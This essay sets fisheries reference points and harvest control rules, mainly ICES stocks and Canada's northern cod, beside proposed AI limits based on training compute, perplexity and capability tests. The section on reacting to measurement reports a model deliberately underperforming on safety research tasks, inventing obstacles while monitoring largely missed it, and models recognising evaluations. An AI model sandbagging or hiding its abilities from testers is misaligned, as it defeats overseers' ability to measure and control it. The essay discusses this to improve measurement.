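A measure can allow for delay by counting losses that are already bound to happen. In November 2026, Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the world's frozen regions, which could become a tenth planetary boundary. They count ice that is bound to melt as already lost. Globaïa reports their figures as 27.63 million gigatonnes of ice on land, slightly above the proposed minimum of 27.48 million. But past warming has already committed at least 0.64 million gigatonnes to melting, which leaves at most 26.99 million, below the limit. A manager who looked only at today's ice would conclude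 that there was still room.

### What the critics object to

Many ecologists doubt that biodiversity loss has a global threshold. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm argued that the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity was vague and encouraged harmful policies. They saw no evidence that the living world reaches a tipping point at some global rate of extinction. A forest in Brazil and a reef in Indonesia lose species for different reasons and with different effects, and adding up those losses doesn't establish a planet-wide threshold.

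Rockström and colleagues replied in the same journal that the critics had misread the framework, which had never assumed that every process has a global tipping point. Some processes, such as climate change, may well have one, while others gradually wear down the Earth's resilience. In both cases, they set the boundary short of the range where they judge the danger to begin. Montoya and colleagues asked in response in what sense such a limit was a planetary boundary. Rockström and colleagues had rebutted the charge that the framework invents tipping points, but they had also conceded that some of the boundaries are judgements about how much risk to accept. People can reasonably disagree about those judgements in a way that they can't about the melting point of ice.

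The best evidence on how often thresholds occur is *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020). Hillebrand and colleagues pooled 36 meta-analyses, covering more than 4,600 experimental measurements of how natural communities respond to pressures such as warming and added nutrients. The effects rarely jumped once the pressure passed a certain level, as they should if thresholds were common. Mostly they grew, and became more variable, as the pressure increased. The researchers concluded that scientists are unlikely to be able to quantify safe operating spaces.

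They also ran simulations with a built-in threshold and tried to find it. A little random variation in the responses was enough to hide it. So more experiments of this kind are unlikely to show where a boundary should go, even if a threshold exists.

When the planetary boundaries framework first appeared, the biogeochemist William Schlesinger argued in *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation* (2009) that a limit invites people to carry on with bad habits until they come close to it, by which time it may be too late to change. A boundary at 350 ppm can make 340 look harmless. If damage builds up steadily from the first unit, as it seems to in most of the experiments that Hillebrand and colleagues pooled, the limit gives no reason to stop at 200 instead of 340. This problem matters less for the seven boundaries that people have already crossed than for a new limit on a growing activity, where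 companies may design their products to fit just under it.

### Training compute

Proposals for AI face the same four tests. The table rates five quantities that a regulator might limit.

| Quantity | Tied to the harm? | Measurable in time? | Within a regulator's power? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, before training starts | Yes | Partly |
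| Perplexity | Partly, since it leaves out later training | Yes, during training | Yes, with access to the company | No, if the company chooses the text |
| Capability index | More closely | Only once a model exists | Indirectly | No |
| Computing power for running models | To the scale of use | Yes, with access to the company | Yes | Partly |
| Data-centre energy | Loosely | Yes, from outside | Yes | Mostly |

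Lawmakers chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models a good approximation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so this one would face extra duties. California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶, and would not count it as a frontier model.

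A company knows the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) before training starts, so a regulator can apply the limit before the model exists. Training also needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. These advantages explain why lawmakers chose compute when they had few alternatives.

The weak point of a limit on training compute is its link to harm, because companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below even the European threshold. Fisheries managers call this problem technological creep, but a boat's fishing power typically grows by a few percent a year, so a limit on days at sea goes out of date much more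 slowly.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the company's Claude models from that year fall below 10²⁶ operations. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models therefore misses most of the recent ones from one of the leading companies. The laws allow some correction, since the European Commission can designate a model below its own threshold as posing systemic risk, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027. But a fixed threshold needs frequent revision to keep covering the kind of models legislators meant it to cover.

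Companies have also moved much of their effort away from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws around the world assume AI becomes more capable by making this stage larger, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length while answering. California's count includes later training, but no count of training operations covers the computing a model uses to think through a question. A company can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model a good deal of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute.

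### Perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes measuring the first stage of training by what it achieves instead of how much computing it uses. Its measure is perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on common limits tied to progress in monitoring AI.

At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the loss at that point is −ln p, which is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity, L, and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

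OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

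Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so it could happen entirely between a regulator's annual checks. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but points out that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

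Pachocki argues that the link between perplexity and ability is causal, because modern AI at bottom compresses text and better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. A model that predicts a mathematical proof well must have learned some mathematics. Experiments on much smaller models partly support this, since perplexity predicted their performance on new tasks better than size or training compute did. Perplexity also automatically accounts for more efficient methods, which training compute doesn't.

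But a model's abilities also come from later training, above all reinforcement learning, in which developers reward answers that score well. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, emphasised in his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but their index scores are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so it should be the stronger model, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

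Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity cap set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed all the progress between those two models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a cap could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies. A real cap would probably achieve less, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else. Kaplan fears this shift because more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous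 path", according to the post quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Perplexity can also mislead about accuracy. Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. One is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of only 60%. Its average loss is −(0.9 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.4), or 0.55. The other is right 80% of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, for an average loss of 0.50. The second model has better perplexity even though it gets more answers wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that when a new model is more confident, it has better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

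Comparing companies is harder still, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 130 on a passage. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, although the second predicted the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each company would still be testing on its own private code, which is why Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable, not their levels.

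An independent body could keep a common test text and run every company's models on it. The text would have to stay secret, or it would end up in the training data, so the testers would need access to each company's raw models. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI's proposal nor a later essay by its leaders mentions an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post suggests independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

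Without outside testers, companies could easily get around a cap. They normally want their scores to look good, but under a cap they would want them to look bad. A company could leave most computer code out of pretraining, score poorly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. It would stay within the limit and still have much the same product.

### Capability indexes

An index of what finished models can do would pick up the gains that perplexity misses. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The usual way to build such a scale gives each model an ability A and each test a difficulty B, and assumes that the model's score is

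1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

where k describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With k = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model 2 points above it scores 88%, and one 4 points above it scores 98%. A further 2 points add less than 2 percentage points. Once models are well above a test's difficulty, then, the test says almost nothing about how far above it they are, and researchers have to keep building harder ones. The units are also a product of the statistical model, so a gain of ten points at the top of the scale needn't mean the same as ten points in the middle.

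Harder tests are running short for AI R&D capabilities, the area that matters most for internal deployment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Another difficulty is that an index score arrives only after a company has trained a model, when the company's researchers may already be using it.

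Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because benchmarks are open to interpretation and companies can game them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). Kaplan answers that companies can game perplexity too. Both are right, which is a reason to use several measures that fail in different ways. Kaplan's list includes overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are much closer to the feared harms than any general score. A company whose models have modest general capability could still be handing them most of its research, and a regulator worried about runaway research would want to measure that directly.

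### Running models and powering them

None of these measures limits how much people use a model once it exists. A typical language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 10,000 tokens. Training it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to produce 4.5 billion answers of that length. A company can stay within a limit on training and still run a million copies of the model.

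Computing power for running models is therefore the natural control variable for fears about scale, such as a vast number of AI systems doing research inside one company. It is comparable to fishing effort, and the same amount of either achieves more each year. For computing power, this is because software improves and smaller models match older, larger ones. The operator of a data centre can count busy chips fairly easily, but the count doesn't show whether the chips are being used to serve customers, help build the next model or run a harmless simulation. To tell these uses apart, a regulator would need access to the company's records, and the company would have a reason to label internal research as something else.

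Electricity is the easiest of the five quantities to check from outside, because large data centres need grid connections and cooling equipment that inspectors can see. If chips perform 4 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 100 megawatts for 29 days. Chips twice as efficient would halve that energy, so a fixed energy cap would allow twice as much computation. Meter readings also don't show whether the electricity was used for training or video streaming. Energy therefore works better as a check on what companies report than as the quantity to cap. For example, a company that reported a small training run while its data centre drew full power for three months would need to explain the discrepancy.

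### Fish don't react to being measured

Fishing crews, fisheries ministers, governments that report their emissions and AI companies all react to being measured. But an AI system, unlike a cod in a stock survey, can itself recognise a test and change what it does, which has no parallel in the older fields.

OpenAI reported such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to catch the behaviour.

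The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. It shows that a score can depend on what a model infers about the work's purpose, though it isn't evidence that a model has tried to stay under a capability limit. A test of dangerous abilities is the kind of work that might raise such doubts. A regulator who saw only the 10% would have underestimated the model by more than a third.

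A regulator could correct for a constant error of that size, but the error may grow with the danger. Suppose a model's true success rate on a risky task doubles from 16% to 32%, while the share of its ability that it fails to show rises from zero to half. The measured rate would stay at 16% and would not trigger the limit. The trawler catch rates for northern cod failed in a similar way. Pachocki expects that, over the next window of log-perplexity, more models will be able to tell when they are being evaluated or trained, and the main methods for auditing them will decline further.

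Testers can compute perplexity from the probabilities that a raw model gives to a fixed text, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue tasks, so there is no task for it to do badly on purpose. The debate between the companies has mostly overlooked this advantage. It doesn't make up for what perplexity leaves out, but it makes perplexity useful for checking the other measures. If a new model has a much lower perplexity than the last one but hardly scores better on tests of dangerous abilities, the testers should suspect the tests. They can also do what OpenAI did and give the model the same work under different descriptions to see whether its score changes.

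## Placing reference points and safety margins

Once managers have chosen what to measure, they have to decide which value is dangerous and how far short of it to start acting. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the north-east Atlantic, uses two reference points for most well-studied stocks. The lower one, Blim, is the limit reference point, the spawning stock size below which ICES doubts that the stock can replace itself properly. The higher one, Bpa (for "precautionary approach"), adds a safety margin. For both stocks described below, Bpa is also the trigger, the point at which ICES begins to advise lighter fishing.

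Blim often comes from the stock's own history. For cod in the western English Channel and southern Celtic Sea (divisions 7.e–k), it is 4,200 tonnes. ICES's *Cod (Gadus morhua) in divisions 7.e–k* (2025) explains that the spawning stock was about that size in 2005, the lowest level from which anyone had seen some recovery. By 2012 it had grown to about 13,700 tonnes. The limit reflects only what had been observed, since nobody in 2005 knew what would happen to a smaller stock.

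ICES had better data for northern hake, which live between the Bay of Biscay and the North Sea. Its scientists plotted the number of young fish against the weight of spawning females and fitted a line that rises and then goes flat. Fewer spawners mean fewer young only to the left of the bend. ICES's *Hake (Merluccius merluccius) in subareas 4, 6, and 7* (2025) puts the bend, and therefore Blim, at 61,563 tonnes of females.

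The margin comes from a formula:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and σ describes the error in the stock estimate. A σ of 0.15 means the estimate is typically off by about 15% in either direction. The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. So if the best estimate of the stock equals Bpa, there is a 5% chance that the true stock is below Blim.

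For hake, σ is 0.147, so the multiplier is exp(0.242), or 1.27, and Bpa is 78,405 tonnes. For the cod, ICES multiplies by 1.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2. The result is 5,880 tonnes, which ICES lists as 5,800.

### The 5% test

ICES applies the same 5% risk limit to fishing rates. Scientists simulate a stock over many years at a constant rate of fishing and count how often it drops below Blim. The highest acceptable rate keeps the stock above Blim with 95% probability. For hake this rate is 0.54, which would remove about 42% of the fish in a year if none died of other causes. ICES advises 0.24 because it gives the best long-term catch.

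If a stock has a 5% chance of being below the limit in any one year, and the years are independent, it has a 64% chance of being below it at least once in two decades. Bad years tend to come in runs, so the real figure is lower, but a manager who accepts this test still accepts that the stock will probably cross the limit at some point. Accepting that is reasonable only if stocks usually recover.

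Hake recovered after its spawning females fell below today's Blim in 1986 and to about 29,000 tonnes, less than half of Blim, in 1998. ICES forecast 110,000 tonnes for 2026. The cod has been below Blim since 2017, and the forecast for 2026 was 368 tonnes, 9% of the limit. ICES estimated a 97% chance that the stock would still be below Blim in 2027 even with no fishing in 2026. It has advised zero catch for every year since 2019, but governments have continued to allow some, including 644 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2025 for a somewhat larger area. Almost every boat that fishes near the seabed there catches cod.

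So hake recovered from well below its limit, while the cod's one recovery from 4,200 tonnes was no guarantee of another.

### What σ leaves out

The formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. ICES warns that its cod assessment tends to overestimate the spawning stock. The hake assessment had a similar bias until 2025, with each new year of data tending to lower the earlier estimates. If estimates are too high more often than too low, the true chance of the stock being below the limit is more than 5%.

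A larger omission is doubt about the limit itself. If Blim for the cod should have been 6,000 tonnes, then a Bpa of 5,800 is already on the wrong side of it, however accurately scientists count the fish. One could widen the margin to allow for this. If τ describes the uncertainty about the limit, and the two errors are independent, the multiplier becomes

exp(1.645√(σ² + τ²))

Canadian figures for northern cod show the difference. In 2024 the published range for the stock alone implied a σ of about 0.17, and so a margin of 1.3. Canadian scientists also published a range for the stock divided by its limit, which includes the statistical error in both and implies a combined σ of 0.27 and a margin of 1.6. Even the wider margin makes no allowance for the possibility that they had defined the limit wrongly, and they had changed the definition only a few months earlier.

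### The long closure of northern cod

The history of this stock shows why they had trouble. In 1968, after European factory trawlers arrived, boats took 810,000 tonnes, about three times the average yearly catch of the 1950s. Jake Rice, who joined Canada's fisheries department in 1982 and later became its chief scientist, told the University of Washington website Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in 1985 and 1986, when offshore catches were soaring while inshore crews had some of their worst summers in a generation.

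The northern cod stock kept shrinking for three years after the government closed the fishery in 1992. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's model, the adult death rate from causes other than recorded fishing peaked at 2.5 a year, which leaves about 8% of the fish alive after twelve months. Some of the fish probably starved, because capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Others may have been caught but not reported. The department's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) leaves both possibilities open.

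The cod fishery closure was meant to last two years but went on much longer. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) describes a fish plant in Port Union that employed about 1,000 people before 1992 and 200 after it reopened to process shrimp. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than 5% of the adult cod each year. The stock still grew little until about 2010, rose until 2016 and then stalled.

### A limit that moved

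From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last decade in which the stock had produced a moderate number of young. In 2021, the stock was at about half that limit.

In October 2023 scientists reviewed a new model that started in 1954 instead of 1983 and included counts of young cod and the supply of capelin. They also adopted a new limit, 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. The new model put the 2021 stock at 368,000 tonnes, slightly less than the old model's 411,000. Yet the stock went from 0.52 times its limit to 1.16 times. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says the better status came from lowering the limit, "not an increase in the quantity of cod".

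The department's 2024 assessment describes the old limit as roughly 40% higher than the new one, but figures from the 2023 review imply that the limit fell much further. If 411,000 tonnes was 0.52 times the old limit, that limit was about 790,000 tonnes. If 368,000 tonnes was 1.16 times the new limit, the new limit was about 317,000 tonnes. That is about 40% of the old limit, which may be the intended meaning of the assessment's figure.

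Even a 40% change in the limit would equal the entire standard ICES margin of 1.4. A change by a factor of 2.5 is nearly three such margins multiplied together, so a manager who kept the stock 40% above the new limit would still have been far below the old one.

The table shows the limit across the department's assessments. The implied limit is the stock estimate divided by the published ratio of stock to limit. The last column gives the forecast chance that the stock would be below the limit three years later, with catches at about the level the government then allowed.

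| Assessment | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Multiple of limit | Implied limit (tonnes) | Quota that followed (tonnes) | Chance of being below limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in 2021, old method | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 | Closed | – |
| Stock in 2021, new method | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 | Closed | – |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 | 18,000 | About 49% |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 | 38,000 | 27% |
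| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 | 59,000 | About 5% |

### Reopening at even odds

The Canadian government ended the closure in June 2024. Its scientists had just estimated a 22% chance that the stock was already below the new limit. They found no level of catch, including zero, at which the stock was more likely to grow than to shrink. An ICES-style margin of 1.4 times the limit would have put the trigger at about 386,000 tonnes, so the fishery reopened with the stock between the limit and the trigger.

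In the government's defence, fishing made little difference to these odds. The chance of the stock being below the limit by 2027 was 42% with no fishing and about 49% with the catch the government allowed. Food supply and natural deaths accounted for most of the danger. Small inshore boats had also been landing about 13,000 tonnes a year during the closure, so the new quota of 18,000 was a modest increase. But a 42% risk from causes a minister can't control is not a good reason to add more risk through fishing.

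A year later the outlook had improved. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the stock at twice its limit, with less than a 1% chance of being below it. The minister more than doubled the quota. A three-year forecast gave the stock a 73% chance of staying above the limit, which Government of Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) called a "high probability". The remaining 27% risk is more than five times what ICES accepts when it tests fishing rates, although the ICES test uses a long-run simulation, so the two are not strictly comparable. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Quota Hike Defies Science, Risks Collapse* (2025) cited another figure from the stock assessment, a 71% chance that the stock would shrink within three years.

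In 2026 the scientists found that their tagging data conflicted with their other sources. Crews who catch a tagged cod are supposed to send in the tag, and the number of returned tags had not risen even though catches had. The scientists left out the tagging data from 2020 onwards until they could find the cause. That lowered their estimate of the 2025 stock from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000, so the estimate behind the 2025 quota was about 17% higher than the new one. Their estimate of the 2024 stock went from 342,000 tonnes to 444,000 and back down to 338,000 in three successive assessments.

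On the 2026 figures, the risk had come close to the ICES standard. The new quota is about 11% of the spawning stock. Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, told Forward that the recognised standard for sustainable fishing is about 20%. He does not expect the quota increase to harm the stock.

### Was the lower limit right?

The government's scientists had good reasons to change the limit. The new limit uses a record going back to the 1950s instead of an average from the 1980s alone. The new method also accounts for how well fish survive and grow, as well as how many young each spawner produces. Rice told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the sea had become less productive and that managers were tied to a rebuilding target the stock could no longer reach. Rice was confident that the stock was well above any level at which it would spiral downwards, but conceded that there was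 too little data to place the new limit with complete confidence.

Oceana Canada (2025) objected to relying so heavily on the new framework, which it said had been in use for only two years and was already showing systematic errors. It calculated that the stock would be at 86% of its limit under the old definition. In September 2025 the department also set an upper line at twice the limit, above which it calls the stock healthy. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) pointed out that this line was 270,000 tonnes below the old danger line. It added that scientists set the limit, but managers set the upper line and can come under industry pressure.

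After the 2026 assessment, Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* argued that the classification had changed more than the stock. This is fair for the years up to 2024, but it goes too far after that, because in the 2026 model the stock grew by about 60% between 2024 and 2026.

I find the case for some reduction convincing, since a limit set at a stock size the sea can no longer support would keep a fishery closed forever. But the new method has no obvious stopping point. When more cod die of natural causes, the stock that would give the largest sustainable catch gets smaller, and the limit falls with it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned in 2024 that if natural deaths rise, the same weight of fish will look healthier. The implied limit has fallen at every assessment since the revision, by a quarter in total. If conditions get bad enough, a stock could shrink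 for years without crossing its limit.

As a simple precaution, the department could publish the stock's status under both the old and the new definition for several years after any change. In 2025 the public had to get one correct figure, "twice the limit", from the government and another, "86% of the limit", from a campaign group.

### How often limits are in the wrong place

A limit marks a true threshold only if something changes for the worse below it. In fish, the usual candidate is depensation, in which each spawner leaves fewer surviving young once spawners become scarce. This may happen because spawners struggle to find mates or because predators eat a larger share of the young. A stock with strong depensation can keep shrinking even after fishing stops.

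In *Population Dynamics of Exploited Fish Stocks at Low Population Levels* (1995), Myers, Barrowman and colleagues tested 128 fish stocks for depensation and found clear signs of it in only three. For most stocks, the limit therefore probably marks a region of poor productivity with no tipping point beneath it, which would help explain how hake recovered from half of its Blim. But a test can only detect depensation in stocks that have fallen low enough to show it, and few of the 128 had spent long near zero.

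Later work on cod is less reassuring. When Canadian scientists fitted the new model for northern cod, they found little evidence of depensation and no clear stock size below which the supply of young was impaired. They contrast this with the neighbouring stock off the south coast of Newfoundland, citing Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022). That stock has been below its limit since 2000, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated a more than 99% chance that it would still be below the limit in 2026. Borrowing a limit from a similar system is risky if two neighbouring stocks of the same species can differ this much.

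Scientists can also misjudge where a stock is relative to the limit. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), Edgar, Bates and colleagues compared original estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same stocks and years. The original estimates for overfished stocks were generally too high, and reported recoveries were often not real. After allowing for this bias, they concluded that 85% more stocks had probably collapsed (fallen below a tenth of their historical maximum) than recognised.

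The errors are worst in the stocks closest to danger, so a safety margin that uses a multiplier of 1.4 for every stock gives the depleted ones too little protection and the healthy ones perhaps more than they need.

### Capability thresholds

The nearest thing to Blim in AI is a capability threshold. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe abilities a model must not have unless stronger safeguards are in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

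This limit is stated in words, so testers have to decide which scores correspond to it. ICES could point to 2005, when the cod fell to 4,200 tonnes and came back. Nobody has seen how the world copes with a model with Critical abilities, so OpenAI had to place the line by judgement. In the margin formula, τ is large and nobody has data to estimate it. OpenAI also writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them, as Canada's managers did with their upper line. The northern cod case suggests watching for revisions made just as a limit starts to bind.

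OpenAI's practice resembles a precautionary margin in one respect. In August 2026, before releasing the model Astra, the company announced that early tests meant it could not rule out the Critical level, and it treated that doubt as a reason to act. ICES likewise acts when it can't exclude with 95% confidence the crossing of a limit, though OpenAI put no number on its doubt. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, refusals do little to address the risks of internal deployment.

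### A margin for something that grows

A fisheries margin mostly has to cover error, because a stock of long-lived fish rarely changes out of recognition between yearly surveys. An AI margin has to cover growth as well. If an ability doubles every D months, and t is the time between tests plus the time it takes to put safeguards in place, a trigger should lie below the limit by a factor of

2^(t/D) × exp(1.645σ)

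The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

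Suppose the limit is a task of 40 hours, t is six months and σ is 0.2. With a doubling time of 8 months, the margin is a factor of 2.3, so restrictions should begin when models can manage tasks of 17 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the margin is a factor of 3.4 and restrictions should begin at 12 hours. A regulator who had set the trigger in November would have found it too high three months later. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend.

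These tests also tend to underestimate what models can do. AISI found that standard tests cap how much computing a model may use, and that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A test with a low cap can therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Tests can also understate a model's ability if the model holds back, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. σ does not cover these errors, just as it does not cover the bias in the cod assessments.

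The institute also tests whether models can carry out every step of an attack on a simulated computer network without help. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks.

The simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones. AISI notes that they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that beats one might still fail against a company with an attentive security team.

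Pass-or-fail tests have another weakness as a basis for triggers. One model might fail every time and the next pass every time, with no intermediate result to set off a warning. Repeated failures also leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence), and a score of zero doesn't show whether it came close to succeeding.

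Tests with several levels of difficulty are more useful for setting triggers. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a graded set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. A trigger set at, say, 10% on the hard challenges would have tripped before Astra arrived, while one set at the first Elite success would not have tripped for either model.

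## Writing a rule that moves the cap, and testing it before use

A trigger is only useful if people know beforehand what will happen when the measurement crosses it. In fisheries, a harvest control rule sets the cap with a fixed formula, so the cap moves with the stock and nobody has to negotiate each cut from scratch.

ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets out the rule for well-studied, long-lived stocks. Scientists estimate the spawning stock, project it forward to the year the advice is for, and compare it with the trigger. At or above the trigger, they advise fishing at the target rate, which gives the largest long-term catch that passes the 5% risk test. Below the trigger, they reduce the rate in proportion:

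advised rate = target rate × (spawning stock / trigger)

If the reduced rate would leave the stock below its limit, ICES looks for a lower rate that would bring it back above. It advises zero catch when no fishing rate gives the stock a better than 50% chance of being above the limit a year later (ICES, 2024).

For cod in the western English Channel and southern Celtic Sea, the target fishing rate is 0.29, which would remove about 25% of the fish in a year if none died of other causes. The trigger is 5,800 tonnes. If the stock falls from there to 5,000 tonnes, the advised rate falls to 0.29 × 5,000/5,800, or 0.25. Because boats then take a smaller share of fewer fish, this 14% drop in the stock cuts the catch by about 24%.

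At 2,900 tonnes the formula gives 0.145. But 2,900 tonnes is below the 4,200-tonne limit, so the zero-catch test applies, and boats may fish only if the stock would still have a better than even chance of recovering to above the limit. At the 368 tonnes forecast for 2026, the formula alone would have allowed a catch of 17 tonnes, according to ICES, but the zero-catch test overrode it.

### How steeply to cut

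The sloping part of this rule is short. Between 5,800 and 4,200 tonnes the rate falls only from 0.29 to 0.21, and below that the advice can drop straight to zero. Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez (2024), in *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management*, argue for a steeper slope. In their model, managers know that their picture of the stock is partly wrong, and they plan for the most harmful error within a set range. That error is one that makes bad years for young fish last longer than the data suggest. Managers who plan for a long bad run should cut fishing early instead of waiting, as they could if they expected the run to end soon.

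Their rule of thumb is to cut the fishing rate by 2% for every 1% the stock is below its target, so fishing stops when the stock is at half the target. The table applies this rule to the cod, treating the trigger as the target.

| Spawning stock (tonnes) | Rate under the ICES rule | Rate under the steeper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,800 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 4,200 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
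| 2,900 | Zero-catch test | 0 |

The steeper rule gives fishing crews more warning before a closure, but it reduces their catch more whenever a low estimate is wrong.

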